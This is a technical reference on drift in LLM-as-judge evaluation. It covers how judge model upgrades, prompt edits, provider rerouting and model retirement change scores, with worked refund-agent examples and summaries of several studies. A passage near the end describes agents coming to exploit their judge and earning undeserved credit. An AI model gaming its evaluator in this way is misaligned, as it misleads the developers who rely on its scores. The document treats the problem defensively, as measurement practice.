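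The new judge is more accurate, giving the right verdict on 920 conversations compared with 870 for the old judge. Most of the fall in the score comes from bad work that the old judge wrongly passed. A team that didn't know the judge had been replaced might blame its latest change to the agent and undo it. The team could also miss a real improvement. If the agent's true success rate had risen to 73% at the same time, the new judge would have reported 67%, the same score as before.

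The size of the drop depends on the agent. For an agent with a true rate of 95%, the old judge reports 91.5% and the new one about 86%, a difference of less than 6 points. So the team can't make old and new scores comparable by adding 11 points to every new score.

### What counts as judge drift

Judge drift is a change in the scores of unchanged work caused by a change in the judge or its settings. *Who Drifted* (2026) describes experiments that created drift in both ways. In one, a smaller model rescored the same replies. In the other, the original model rescored them with a stricter prompt, which told it to choose the lower of two adjacent scores when in doubt.

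A team's weekly pass rate can also move for other reasons. The table shows which comparison isolates each one.

| Cause | Example | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Judge drift | The provider replaces the judge | Both judges score the same stored transcripts |
| Changed agent | A new prompt makes the agent omit its reasons | One judge scores both agents on the same tasks |
| Changed tasks | The team adds gift-card orders | One judge scores one agent on the old and new tasks |
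| Random variation | Nothing has changed | The same agent runs again, or the same judge scores the same transcripts again |

A disagreement between two sets of scores is informative only if it exceeds the random variation in a judge's own scores. If two judges disagree on 5% of transcripts, but each also disagrees with itself on 5% when it scores them twice, the team has no evidence of drift. Im's judge agreed with itself far more often than with τ²-bench's scoring for every combination of agent and domain, so random variation does not explain that gap.

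Telling a changed agent from a changed judge is harder than the table suggests, because an unchanged judge can make different mistakes on different agents' work. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026), three judges graded patches from 35 programming agents on the same 250 software issues. The more capable the agent, the more often the judges accepted its failed patches. On τ-bench conversations, one judge reversed a nine-point gap between two agents because it penalised a procedural habit that the benchmark's scoring ignores. On a chart of weekly scores, these effects could look like judge drift even though the judges stayed the same.

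### Shifted scale, changed order and lost resolution

An average score shows only part of what a new judge does differently. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, model a judge's score as the result of several steps. The judge forms an impression of the work on each criterion, multiplies each impression by a weight, adds them up with a constant and converts the total into a score:

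score = g(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b)

Here z₁ and z₂ are the impressions, w₁ and w₂ are their weights, b is the constant, and g is a function that gives higher scores to higher totals. A new version can change b, the weights or g.

Changing the judge model can shift every score by the same amount. Suppose a judge scores refund explanations from 1 to 10, and its new version gives each one a point less. The explanations keep their order, but some now fall below the pass mark. The team can convert old scores into new ones by subtracting a point.

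A new judge model can change the ranking if it weights the criteria differently. For example, the old judge might weight accuracy at 0.7 and warmth at 0.3, and the new judge might reverse them.

| Reply | Accuracy | Warmth | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| B | 5 | 8 | 5.9 | 7.1 |
| C | 6 | 10 | 7.2 | 8.8 |

The new judge reverses the ranking of replies A and B. Replies A and C had the same old score, but their new scores differ by 4 points, so no formula can predict the new scores from the old ones alone, and the new judge has to score the replies itself.

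If g becomes nearly flat, the judge loses resolution and gives almost the same score to work of different quality. Its explanations may still describe the differences, even when nearly every reply gets a 7. Converting such scores is pointless because they no longer contain the information the team needs.

This model of scoring assumes that both judge versions form the same impressions of the work, but a newer version may detect different faults. Nobody can observe the impressions or weights directly, so an experiment can show that the order changed but not which criterion gained weight.

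### Three pairs of open-weight judges

Zhang and Yang tested three pairs of open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and keep, so they could fix each version exactly. The judges scored research proposals based on machine-learning conference submissions, for which the researchers had human ratings and lists of verified defects.

The table gives the average shift on 220 proposals (300 for Mistral) and the separation between 12 sound and 12 flawed proposals, both in standard deviations. The rank correlation is 1 if both versions put the proposals in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated.

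| Judge change | Average shift | Separation of sound and flawed work | Rank correlation between versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 1.88 to 3.17 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter (not significant) | 1.00 to 3.92 | 0.51 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 0.73 to 0.24 | 0.18 |

To measure random variation, Zhang and Yang had every judge score the proposals a second time. The rank correlation between two runs of the same version was 0.68 to 0.82, except for the old Mistral judge, where it was 0.34. In all three pairs, scores from the two versions agreed less than scores from two runs of either version.

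The new Qwen version mainly shifted the scale, grading weak, average and strong proposals more leniently. Some proposals still changed rank, and a linear conversion of the old scores explained less than 8% of the variation in how far individual proposals moved.

Gemma's average score shifted only slightly because larger changes in opposite directions partly offset each other. The new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the weakest third of proposals and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third. Zhang and Yang classify this as a change in the order of the proposals. A judge could produce the same pattern by spreading its scores more widely without reordering any proposals, so the low rank correlation is better evidence of reordering. The change was also an improvement, since the new Gemma judge's scores followed the human ratings more closely than those of any of the other five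 judges.

The new Mistral version's scores distinguished less between proposals than the old version's. It gave 93% of proposals the same score, even though its explanations were specific to each proposal and shared little wording. When the researchers asked it only to list defects, it listed more for flawed proposals than for sound ones, which the old version had failed to do. The problem arose when the model converted its assessment into a score. A team that checked the judge by reading a few explanations would probably have found them convincing and missed the problem.

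Zhang and Yang also report that 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed with the new Mistral judge. This is weak evidence of the judge's preferences, because 86% of pairs of proposals had tied scores and the selection depended largely on how the program broke ties. Their second set of scores implies that about 34% changed.

The loss of resolution depended on the prompt and the task. Changing the temperature made little or no difference, but rewording the prompt without changing its meaning restored some of the spread in scores. When the same two versions of the judge reviewed 48 pieces of code, half of them with planted bugs, the new version separated good code from bad almost as well as the old one, though the average score rose from 5.0 to 6.8. A judge that works on one kind of material may therefore not work on another.

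Differences in subject knowledge might explain why a new version scores differently. To test this, Zhang and Yang gave both Qwen versions and both Gemma versions the same neutral facts about each proposal. The gap between versions barely narrowed, and irrelevant facts had at least as much effect as relevant ones. The result doesn't rule out this explanation, because the facts covered only about 5% of the known defects.

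The explanations suggest that the old and new versions often assessed the proposals differently. Another model compared the two versions' explanations for proposals whose scores had moved by at least one point. It found that the assessment was the same and only the score differed in 46% of cases for Qwen, 19% for Gemma and 16% for Mistral. In most of the other cases, the two versions cited different defects. No person checked these classifications, so the percentages are rough.

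### Student essays

Severity is a judge's systematic tendency to score low or high relative to a reference. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) measured the severity of 12 judges on 2,377 student essays. Of these, 977 were Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam and 1,400 were in English. Each judge scored each essay three times, except one that became unavailable before the English essays were scored.

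On the exam's scale of 0 to 1,000, the most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores and the harshest averaged 189 below. Yet all 12 judges had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation measures whether higher human scores go with higher judge scores, so it would not change if a judge scored every essay 100 points lower.

The 12 judges included five pairs of older and newer versions, and severity changed between versions in all five pairs by more than chance would explain. The table also shows weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

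| Judge change | Change in average score | Correlation with human scores | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.51 to 0.51 | 0.32 to 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | 0.51 to 0.53 | 0.36 to 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | 0.55 to 0.56 | 0.36 to 0.35 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.47 to 0.50 | 0.18 to 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 | 0.50 to 0.53 | 0.38 to 0.38 |

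Before collecting the data, Sunkavalli predicted "silent drift", in which severity changes while agreement with humans, measured by weighted kappa, stays the same. But kappa clearly changed in four of the five pairs, and the result for Llama was inconclusive.

Kappa rose when the new judge's average moved closer to the human average and fell when it moved away. Llama went from 30 points above the human average to 40 below it, so its distance from the human scores hardly changed. Agreement can therefore miss drift, since a judge can go from too lenient to too strict with the same kappa. Correlation would have been even less useful for detecting drift, because in the second row of the table it rose slightly while the average score fell by 133 points.

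If a school had switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 for grading between two year groups of equal ability, the second group would have appeared about three quarters of a standard deviation worse. But on the English essays, Sonnet 4.6 was more lenient than Sonnet 4.5, on average by about 3% of the score range.

Several features of the study limit what it shows about the models themselves. Sunkavalli used one hosting service for all the judges, so changes in that service's software may account for part of each shift. The judges had to reply in at most 100 tokens, which left no room to reason before scoring. The human scores for the Portuguese essays came from websites where students submit practice essays, so they are a less certain reference than scores from a panel of trained examiners would be.

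### Reviews of research papers

*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) reports the largest score shifts. Guo had 20 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic review papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference, before the conference made its decisions. Each model rated papers from 1 (clear rejection) to 4 (clear acceptance). The accept share is the percentage of papers rated 3 or 4.

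When the judge changed from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5, the share of papers accepted fell from 62% to 10% on 183 randomly chosen papers. Changing from Gemini 3.8 Flash to Gemini 4 Hydrogen lowered the share from 68% to 15% on 60 papers. No paper moved from reject to accept in either comparison. Random variation can't explain changes of this size, because rerunning the same model on 24 papers changed the accept or reject decision for at most five of them.

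Human reviewers gave a 3 or 4 in about 24% of the conference's initial reviews. By that standard, the earlier versions were far too generous and the later ones somewhat too strict. No one can check whether the later verdicts predict acceptance better until the conference announces its decisions on 16 December 2026.

On the 24 papers, the accept share was 82% for Opus 4.6, 46% for 4.7, 54% for 4.8, 17% for 5 and 12% for 5.5. A conference that always used the newest version would have seen the share fall by more than 35 points twice, at 4.7 and at 5, and move by less than 10 points at the other two updates.

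The rankings changed much less than the verdicts. Guo also asked each model to estimate what percentage of submissions a paper was better than. On 57 papers, the estimates of Opus 4.6 and 5.5 had a correlation of 0.73, although the shares of papers they accepted differed by 44 percentage points. Two runs of the same version correlated more strongly, at 0.87 or 0.94, so the two versions did disagree about some papers. They still broadly agreed on which papers were better.

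A modest shift in severity can greatly change the accept share because the models hardly used the ends of the scale. They gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of 475 reviews, so most papers were one point from the opposite decision. The same can happen with any pass mark when many scores are close to it. If the refund judge gives most explanations a 6 or a 7 and the pass mark is 7, a slightly stricter judge could fail a large share of them.

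Guo tried to remove the gap by telling both models that about 30% of submissions are accepted and asking them to rate accordingly. Opus 5.5 stayed at 12%, while Opus 4.6 rose to 92%, so the gap grew to 79 points.

### Exchanging the critiques

The new version may give a stricter verdict because it finds more faults or because it treats the same faults more severely. To distinguish these explanations, Guo removed all ratings and recommendations from the written reviews, then had each version rate its own critiques and the other's without seeing the papers.

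On 79 papers, the accept share fell by 51 points between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5, from 65% to 14%. Guo divides this fall into three parts:

| Part of the change | Effect on the accept share |
|---|---|
| The newer critique replaces the older one | −35 points |
| The newer version rates the same critique | +14 points |
| The two versions differ in how far their own reviews depart from their critiques | −30 points |

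Opus 4.6 gave 65% of the papers a 3 or 4 in its full reviews, but 28% when it saw only its own critiques. Its full reviews were therefore 37 percentage points more generous than its critiques alone supported. For Opus 5.5, the figures were 14% and 7%, so the gap was 7 points, 30 points smaller than for Opus 4.6.

The critique also accounted for the largest part of the change for Gemini, lowering the accept share by 51 points. When a GPT model rated the Opus critiques, the accept share fell by 35 points, as it had with the two Opus versions. After Guo had another model rewrite the critiques in neutral language, 24 points of the fall remained, so harsher wording explains only part of it.

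The rewritten Opus 5.5 critiques listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. A GPT model checked these against 30 of the papers and found support for 83% of Opus 5.5's points and 87% of Opus 4.6's, so Opus 5.5's higher count doesn't seem to come from inventing faults.

The results in the smallest part of the table are less certain. Opus 5.5 was more lenient than Opus 4.6 when rating critiques without the papers, but 14 points stricter when it could also read the papers. A judge's severity can depend on what evidence it is given. A team that changes the judge's input and version at the same time can't tell which change moved the scores.

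### Why comparisons can look stable

At least one study found only small effects. Yang and colleagues tested four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 models, mostly on choosing the better of two answers. Accuracy changed by at most 2.2 percentage points between adjacent releases, and none of the nine tests showed a statistically significant change.

This doesn't conflict with the other results, because pairwise accuracy can't detect a shifted scale. If the old judge would score two replies 8 and 6, and the new one would score them 6 and 4, both would choose the first reply, so their pairwise accuracy would be the same. But with a pass mark of 7, the first reply would pass under the old judge and fail under the new one. We can't tell from the pairwise results whether the MiniMax judges shifted in this way.

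Accuracy can also stay nearly the same when many individual verdicts change. Suppose a new judge changes 51 of 419 verdicts, correcting 30 mistakes and making 21 new ones. Accuracy rises by only 2.1 points, which isn't statistically significant, even though 12% of the verdicts changed.

Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, counted such changes directly. Their judges graded how relevant a passage was to a search query, from 0 to 3, and the researchers compared the grades with human ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was more accurate than version 3.1, but it got 5.7% of passages wrong that the older version had graded correctly. From GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini, 28% of grades went from right to wrong. (The paper describes this as 28% of the older judge's correct grades, but accuracy fell by about 21 points, which is possible only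 if the 28% is a share of all grades.)

The effect of switching to GPT-5 Mini depended on the prompt. With a prompt that asked for a grade directly, accuracy on one set of passages fell from 56% to 36%. With a prompt that first asked a series of questions about each passage, accuracy on the same set rose from 39% to 45%. A team that has tested a new judge with one prompt therefore can't assume the result holds for another prompt.

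The refund team's 11-point fall is also a net figure, so more verdicts may have changed than it shows. Given the two judges' error rates, between 110 and 210 of the 1,000 verdicts must have changed. At the lower end, the new judge fails 110 conversations that the old one passed and passes none that the old one failed. At the upper end, it fails 160 that the old one passed and passes 50 that the old one failed. In that case, developers who used the old verdicts to decide which conversations to study would have missed some failures and spent time on conversations that were fine.

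Switching to a judge model from a different provider can also change the results of pairwise comparisons. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han, 2026), five judge models from three providers compared answers from nine systems, using 4,000 comparisons that people had already judged. The rank correlation between a judge's ordering of the systems and the human ordering ranged from 0.17 to 0.89, so some of these judges would have led a team to choose a different system.

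### Whether newer judges are harsher

The studies contradict the claim that newer judges are always harsher. Sunkavalli found three changes towards strictness and two towards leniency. In Zhang and Yang's study, the new Qwen and Mistral judges were more lenient. The researchers also tested two pairs of hosted models on the same kind of proposals. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, by 0.73 standard deviations on 220 proposals, while DeepSeek's V4 Pro was 0.42 more lenient than V4 Flash on a smaller set. (Pro is a more capable model of the same generation, so that pair doesn't test the effect of age.)

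Guo's results give the claim more support. In six of 11 comparisons between consecutive generations, the accept share fell by 25 to 71 points, and in the other five it changed by 12 points or less in either direction. But three of the six compare different Gemini 4 models with the same Gemini 3.8 Flash, so they aren't independent evidence. Most of the small changes were in OpenAI's models, which gave few papers a 3 or 4 in any generation and so had little room to become stricter. The results suggest that recent models from two providers became harsher reviewers of research papers, but not that judge models generally become harsher.

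The greater strictness may come from stronger models finding more faults, as the exchanged critiques suggest. However, the new Qwen judge cited more faults per proposal than the old one and still gave higher scores. A judge can therefore find more faults without being harsher, perhaps because it gives each one less weight.

Zhang and Yang suggest that the direction of the score change depends on the old judge's mistakes. The old Qwen judge had scored sound proposals too low, so a more accurate successor looked lenient. The old Gemma judge had scored flawed ones too high, so its successor looked strict on those. Likewise, the old judge in the refund example passed too much bad work, so a better judge lowered the score. If that old judge had a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 95% instead, the same agent would have scored 47%, then 59% under a new judge with 95% for both, and the better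 judge would have seemed more lenient. A team that knows its current judge's errors can make a reasonable guess about the direction, but it can infer very little from a release date alone.

### Evidence from agent transcripts

These version comparisons scored essays, papers, proposals, code, search results and short answers, not conversations in which an agent used tools. Studies of agent transcripts have compared judges from different companies or varied the agent, but none measured how success scores change when the judge is upgraded within one model family.

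The closest evidence comes from *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), in which several judges tried to identify the step where an agent went wrong in 47 failed runs. Two GPT-6 judges agreed with each other far more often than with the older GPT-5.5 and o3. Part of this difference was random variation, because the older judges often changed their answers when asked again. The judges didn't score success, so the result doesn't show whether the newer ones would pass fewer agents.

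Comparing judge models from different companies gives some idea of which scores might be sensitive to a change of judge. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to rescore the stored transcripts of two shopping agents. The choice of judge had the least effect on scores for correct tool calls and helpful replies. It had more effect on scores for asking for clarification when needed and for making true claims. Neither judge was stricter on every criterion. If the refund team's judge behaves similarly, its scores for "the agent promised nothing that the policy or tool results don't support" may be more prone to drift than its scores for calling the right tool.

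In *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026), a Qwen judge and a Gemini judge scored 2,070 agent transcripts. Gemini gave higher scores than Qwen on one measure and lower on another, but the two judges' average scores for each combination of model and settings correlated at 0.95 or higher. As with the essays and papers, the choice of judge affected the absolute scores more than the ranking.

The same three kinds of change can occur when a judge only answers true or false. If its scale shifted, the judge would become stricter or more lenient. If its ordering changed, different transcripts would fail. If it lost resolution, it would give almost every transcript the same verdict, much as Im's judge passed nearly everything. How often upgrades cause each of these changes on refund conversations is unknown. Results differed between proposals and code, and between Portuguese and English essays,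 so estimates from other material may not apply.

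## What pinning the judge secures and what it does not

When the refund team's provider replaced the judge, the agent's score fell by 11 points although its work hadn't changed. Teams try to prevent this by pinning the judge, which means fixing its version and settings so that scores from different dates can be compared. The first step is to use a snapshot, a model identifier meant to name one fixed version, rather than an alias, which the provider can point at a newer version. According to Google's release notes, the alias "gemini-flash-latest" moved to a Gemini 3 model in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May. A team whose judge used that alias changed judges at least twice without editing any code.

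### What to fix and what to record

Besides the model, a verdict depends on the judge's instructions, the rubric, the decoding settings (such as temperature and the limit on output length), the client that sends the request, the parser that extracts the verdict, and the fallback rule for unreadable replies. The team should keep all of these under version control and log them with every call. The table shows a record for one verdict on the kettle that a customer tried to return after 40 days.

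| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Material graded | Trial 412: transcript, policy text and order record, all stored |
| Model requested | claude-opus-5-5 |
| Model named in the response | claude-opus-5-5 |
| Platform and API version | Claude API, 2026-10-21 |
| Judge's instructions | Version 4 |
| Rubric | "The reason matches the policy and the order record", version 2 |
| Decoding settings | At most 300 output tokens; temperature not accepted |
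| Client | Grading program 3.2, one retry after a connection error |
| Parser and fallback rule | Version 5; an unreadable reply leaves the trial unscored |
| Time and request number | 4 December 2026, 02:14 UTC; 81f3 |
| Raw reply | Reason: "Delivered 40 days ago; the policy allows 30." Verdict: "true" |
| Recorded verdict | True, without the fallback rule |

A team that keeps the judge's raw replies can fix a faulty parser and rerun it on them without calling the judge again. Sunkavalli's study of essay judges shows how a parser can affect a score. The Brazilian exam in the study awards marks in steps of 40, so 100 isn't a valid mark. The study's program moved invalid marks to the nearest permitted one and rounded down at the midpoint, so 100 became 80. Rounding up would have turned the same reply into 120. Sunkavalli fixed the rule in advance and kept the original marks, along with every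 request and response.

The record should include the settings the provider applied, which may differ from those the team's code sent, as with the unset temperature Tamba found.

### The argument for pinning

The case for pinning rests on four premises:

1. The model's identifier names fixed behaviour.
2. The rest of the grading pipeline stays the same.
3. The version stays available for as long as the team wants to compare scores.
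4. A judge that was valid for the old agent stays valid for new ones, with the same error rates.

If all four hold, the team can tell whether the agent has improved without knowing exactly how accurate the judge is. For a judge with sensitivity a and specificity b, and two agents with true success rates t₁ and t₂, the difference between the observed rates is

observed₂ − observed₁ = (a + b − 1) × (t₂ − t₁)

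As long as the judge does better than chance (a + b − 1 is above zero), a rise in the score that exceeds random variation means the agent has improved, but the team needs the error rates to calculate by how much. If the judge changes between the two runs, the formula no longer applies, and the score can fall even when the agent improves.

Pinning the judge is meant to make scores from different dates comparable by keeping the judge's errors the same. A pinned judge can still give different verdicts on the same transcript, even at temperature 0. Pinning also doesn't make the judge valid. Im's judge passed nearly every conversation, and if pinned, it would be just as lenient next year. Even a true gain of 10 points would raise its pass rate by less than half a point.

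Averaging repeated calls to a pinned judge makes its scores more consistent but not more accurate. Most of Sunkavalli's judges gave repeatable scores with a single call. But on three of the four sets of English essays, even the most accurate judge's typical error was larger than the typical difference between two trained human raters.

### Whether the identifier names fixed behaviour

According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the company doesn't change the weights (the numbers a model learned in training) or the configuration behind an existing model ID. Older Claude IDs contain a date, as in "claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929", and the shorter "claude-sonnet-4-5" was an alias for the latest dated snapshot. IDs from the 4.6 generation onwards have no date, and "claude-sonnet-4-6" is itself the snapshot. Because the two short names look alike but work differently, a team has to check the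 provider's documentation.

Documentation doesn't always make clear whether a model name is pinned to one version. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes snapshots as a way to keep a model's behaviour consistent, but its combined list of snapshots and aliases contains only one name, "gpt-6-astra". A team can't tell from this whether that name will later refer to a newer version.

Fixed weights also don't guarantee fixed behaviour. Anthropic warns that changes to the software around a model, including the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic, can occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. For the refund team, a stricter safety classifier might block the judge from reading transcripts that contain a prompt injection. Those trials would go unscored, and the pass rate could change even with the same judge model.

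Google also sends requests for some older models to newer ones. Gemini 3.7 Flash became generally available on 13 August 2026, and since 8 October Google has sent requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. So even a team that had chosen the full version name instead of an alias kept its judge for eight weeks. On 18 September, Google wrote that its 2.5 models were not deprecated and would be served until further notice, but according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects such announcements, requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro have gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash since 1 December. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the main judge in Ayyagari's study of pinned judges, so repeating the study today under the same model name would test a different judge.

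Firerun's *Gemini 2.5 Calls Reroute to Gemini 3* (2026) calls silent rerouting worse than a shutdown, because a shutdown causes an error immediately. Some rerouted requests fail because the newer models reject certain settings, but a judge request that uses none of those settings keeps returning verdicts, now from another model.

Open weights offer a firmer guarantee that the judge has not changed, because each published version has a revision hash, a code computed from its files that changes if they do. Zhang and Yang identified their six open-weight judges by hash and also fixed the temperature and a seed for each call. A team that hosts its own judge should also record the serving software and hardware, because both can affect rounding. The team must pay for that hardware, and the best open judge it can run may be less accurate than a hosted one. A hash also doesn't make a judge good,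 and the Mistral judge that gave nearly every proposal the same score was pinned in the same way.

### When the prompt or settings change

Editing a judge's prompt can change the scores even when the outputs stay the same, though developers often treat such edits as harmless. In *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Zhu (2026) scored the same model outputs with different versions of a judge's prompt. On eight outputs from a Gemini model, with ChatGPT as the judge, the mean score out of 10 was 0.0 with the original prompt, 8.0 after one revision and 10.0 after another. The judge found that all eight outputs lacked the required sections when it used the original prompt, but that none did when it used either revision.

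The scores for these eight outputs show that pinning the model while editing the prompt can leave a team with scores it can't compare. Eight outputs are too few to show how much a typical edit matters, and the scores alone don't show which prompt was right. Zhu recommends treating each edit as a migration, with criteria for returning to the old version, and never pooling scores from different judge prompts.

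The effect of a prompt also depends on the model. In Zhang and Yang's tests, the rewording restored some of the spread in the newer Mistral judge's scores but left the older judge's scores unchanged. Sunkavalli ranked the judges by severity under two wordings of each rubric, and the two rankings correlated at 0.89 in Portuguese but only 0.56 in English. Teams should therefore pin the model and prompt together, and retest the pair if either changes.

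Providers can remove settings that a team relies on. Tamba notes that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer support temperature, which removes the main remedy for a noisy judge. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the API version dated 21 October 2026 rejects temperature for every model, while earlier versions reject only non-default values on the newer models. A team that pinned Opus 4.6 at temperature 0 therefore also has to pin an earlier API version. Google deprecated temperature in July 2026.

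Being unable to set the temperature probably harms consistency more than comparability. When Sunkavalli compared temperatures of 0 and 0.7, no judge's average score changed by more than 9 points on the 1,000-point scale, whereas one version update had changed a judge's average by 133. But sampling at 0.7 accounted for 38% to 100% of the variance between repeated scores, depending on the judge. A team that can't set the temperature can recover some consistency by averaging several calls.

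Hosted tools can also disappear, along with the prompts stored in them. OpenAI scheduled its evaluation dashboard, the graders that ran in it and its reusable prompts to shut down on 30 November 2026. It advised customers to move their evaluations to Promptfoo and their prompts into their own code. A team that moves may change its client, parser and fallback rule together, even if it copies the prompt exactly. To check for such changes, it can run stored raw replies through both parsers and compare the verdicts.

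### How long a version stays available

Partway through the study, Sunkavalli lost access to one of the 12 judges, all of which ran on Amazon Bedrock, a service that offers models from several companies. After Claude Sonnet 4 had scored the Portuguese essays, its provider classed it as "legacy" and blocked access. A check that sent it 12 fixed essays failed on all 12. Sunkavalli had set the study's plan in advance, and it ruled out a substitute, so the study has a full set of Portuguese scores from Sonnet 4 but no English ones.

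Retirement also affects many of the judges used in other studies. The table gives the retirement dates that Anthropic, OpenAI and Releasebot list for the providers' own services.

| Judge | Studied by | What happens to requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Ayyagari; Sunkavalli | They have failed since 30 November 2026 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Ayyagari | Gemini 3.8 Flash has answered them since 1 December 2026 |
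| GPT-5 Mini | Yu and colleagues | They fail from 11 December 2026 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Im | They fail from 14 January 2027 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Sunkavalli | They fail from 22 January 2027 |

The same model can have different retirement dates on different platforms. Amazon Bedrock and the Claude service that Google manages set their own dates, so Anthropic's don't apply there. Platforms also handle requests for retired models differently. Google Cloud says that such a request typically returns an error on its platform, whereas Google's Gemini API has routed several such requests to a successor.

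Notice periods for model shutdowns are short compared with how long a team might want to follow its agent. Anthropic gives at least 60 days for publicly released models. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models, three for specialised variants and possibly only two weeks for previews. However, it announced the shutdown of GPT-4.1 mini only three months ahead. OpenAI's model list can include a machine-readable shutdown date, so the refund team could check it every night. Anthropic advises customers on cloud platforms to look up the dates that apply to them instead of relying on an email.

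If the refund team pins Claude Opus 5.5 in early December 2026, it can count on about nine and a half months of access, because Anthropic has said it won't retire that model before 22 September 2027. That is enough time to compare weekly scores over several releases, but not to compare one year's holiday season with the next.

Providers offer limited ways to extend access. OpenAI says that some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity after a shutdown. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its models and hopes to make old ones available again, but has given no date. If the model has open weights, the team can keep the files and doesn't depend on either provider.

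### Stronger agents and agents tuned to the judge

The most serious objection to pinning is that an old judge may misgrade agents that are more capable than those it was tested on. Li's three unchanged judges, for example, accepted more of the failed patches from stronger programming agents than from weaker ones.

A judge's severity can also vary with the quality of the work, as it did on Sunkavalli's essays. On the Portuguese essays, the judges averaged 62 points above the human scores for the weakest fifth and 216 points below them for the strongest. Part of this gap is a statistical effect. An essay that a human marker happened to score too generously is more likely to end up in the top fifth, where even an accurate judge would look harsh.

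To remove that effect, Sunkavalli used the English essays, which two trained raters had each scored. He used one rater's scores to sort the essays into quality groups and the other's as the reference for the judges. On two of the four essay sets, all 11 judges still became stricter as quality rose. One set showed no such pattern, and on the long narrative essays the pattern reversed. A pinned judge could therefore hide an agent's progress on one kind of task and exaggerate it on another. The refund team can only find out which applies by having people label some of the new agent's conversations.

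An agent can also come to exploit its judge. Mahmoud and colleagues found that undeserved credit grew when they trained models on a weak judge's scores. Zhang and Yang tested a milder pressure, six rounds of revision with no shared context between calls, and detected no moderate or large gains specific to one judge. They didn't test revision that builds on a shared history, which is closer to how a refund team works. The team's developers read the judge's reasons every week, edit the agent's prompt and remember which edits raised the score. The longer they work with one judge, the more closely the agent may fit that judge's scoring patterns, just as it can come to fit familiar test cases.

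These are good reasons not to rely on a pinned judge alone, but the team doesn't have to replace it. A newer judge, also pinned, can score the same conversations without changing the original series. Suppose that over three months the old judge's pass rate rises from 67% to 73%, while the newer judge's stays at 56%. Either the agent has become better at passing the old judge's checks without serving customers better, or the newer judge is failing to detect a real improvement. People can read a random sample of recent conversations that the old judge passed and the newer one failed. If most of those conversations are bad, the rise to 73% is suspect.

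Agreement between the two judges is weaker evidence, because they may share the same mistakes. Running both on every conversation would double the refund team's nightly judge calls from 960 to 1,920, though a random sample may be enough for the newer judge. The team should decide in advance which judge's score can block a release, since developers could otherwise choose the more favourable one each time. If the team starts running both judges early, it will already have scores from both on the same conversations when the provider retires the old one.

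## Detecting a changed judge and moving to a new one

A provider can retire a pinned judge, or send its requests to another model while the old name still works. The refund team therefore needs a way to notice that its judge has changed and a procedure for moving to a new one. Both require stored transcripts that the team can rescore.

### The anchor set

An anchor set is a fixed set of examples, usually with human labels, that a team rescores to check or calibrate its judge. For the refund agent, each anchor holds a finished transcript, the policy text, the order record and a label. The agent doesn't run again, so changes to the agent can't affect the anchors' scores. If those scores move by more than their usual random variation, the cause must be in the judge model, its prompt and settings, or the parser. This works only with stored transcripts, because if the team reran the agent on 200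 fixed tasks, a change in either the agent or the judge could move the scores.

A good agent produces few failures, so a random sample of its transcripts would make a poor anchor set. Zhang and Yang used 12 anchors known to be sound, 12 known to be flawed and 24 ordinary ones. When they drew eight of these 48 at random, 62% of the draws didn't contain both sound and flawed work, so those draws couldn't show whether a judge separated the two. The refund team's anchor set should cover refunds, refusals and gift-card orders, and include transcripts from several versions of the agent, because a judge's error rates can differ between agents.

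The number of labels needed depends on their use. To estimate sensitivity and specificity, Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling about ten good and ten bad examples, then adding more of whichever kind contributes more uncertainty to the corrected pass rate. If the agent's true success rate is 60%, a set of 200 transcripts should have about 114 bad and 86 good for the refund team's old judge, and about 65 bad and 135 good for the new one. For comparing the two judges, 100 of each is a reasonable compromise.

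The team also has to keep the anchors out of the judge's prompt and other everyday work, because they can leak just as an agent's test cases can. A hash of each anchor file shows whether anyone has edited it. The team should ask the provider whether it returns stored answers to repeated requests, since these could hide a change in the judge.

An unchanged judge can lose agreement with people because the cases or policies have changed. *PromptOps* (2026) calls this "judge drift", a term this reference uses in a different sense. Anchors can't reveal this problem because old transcripts contain none of the new cases, so the team also needs to label a sample of recent conversations from time to time.

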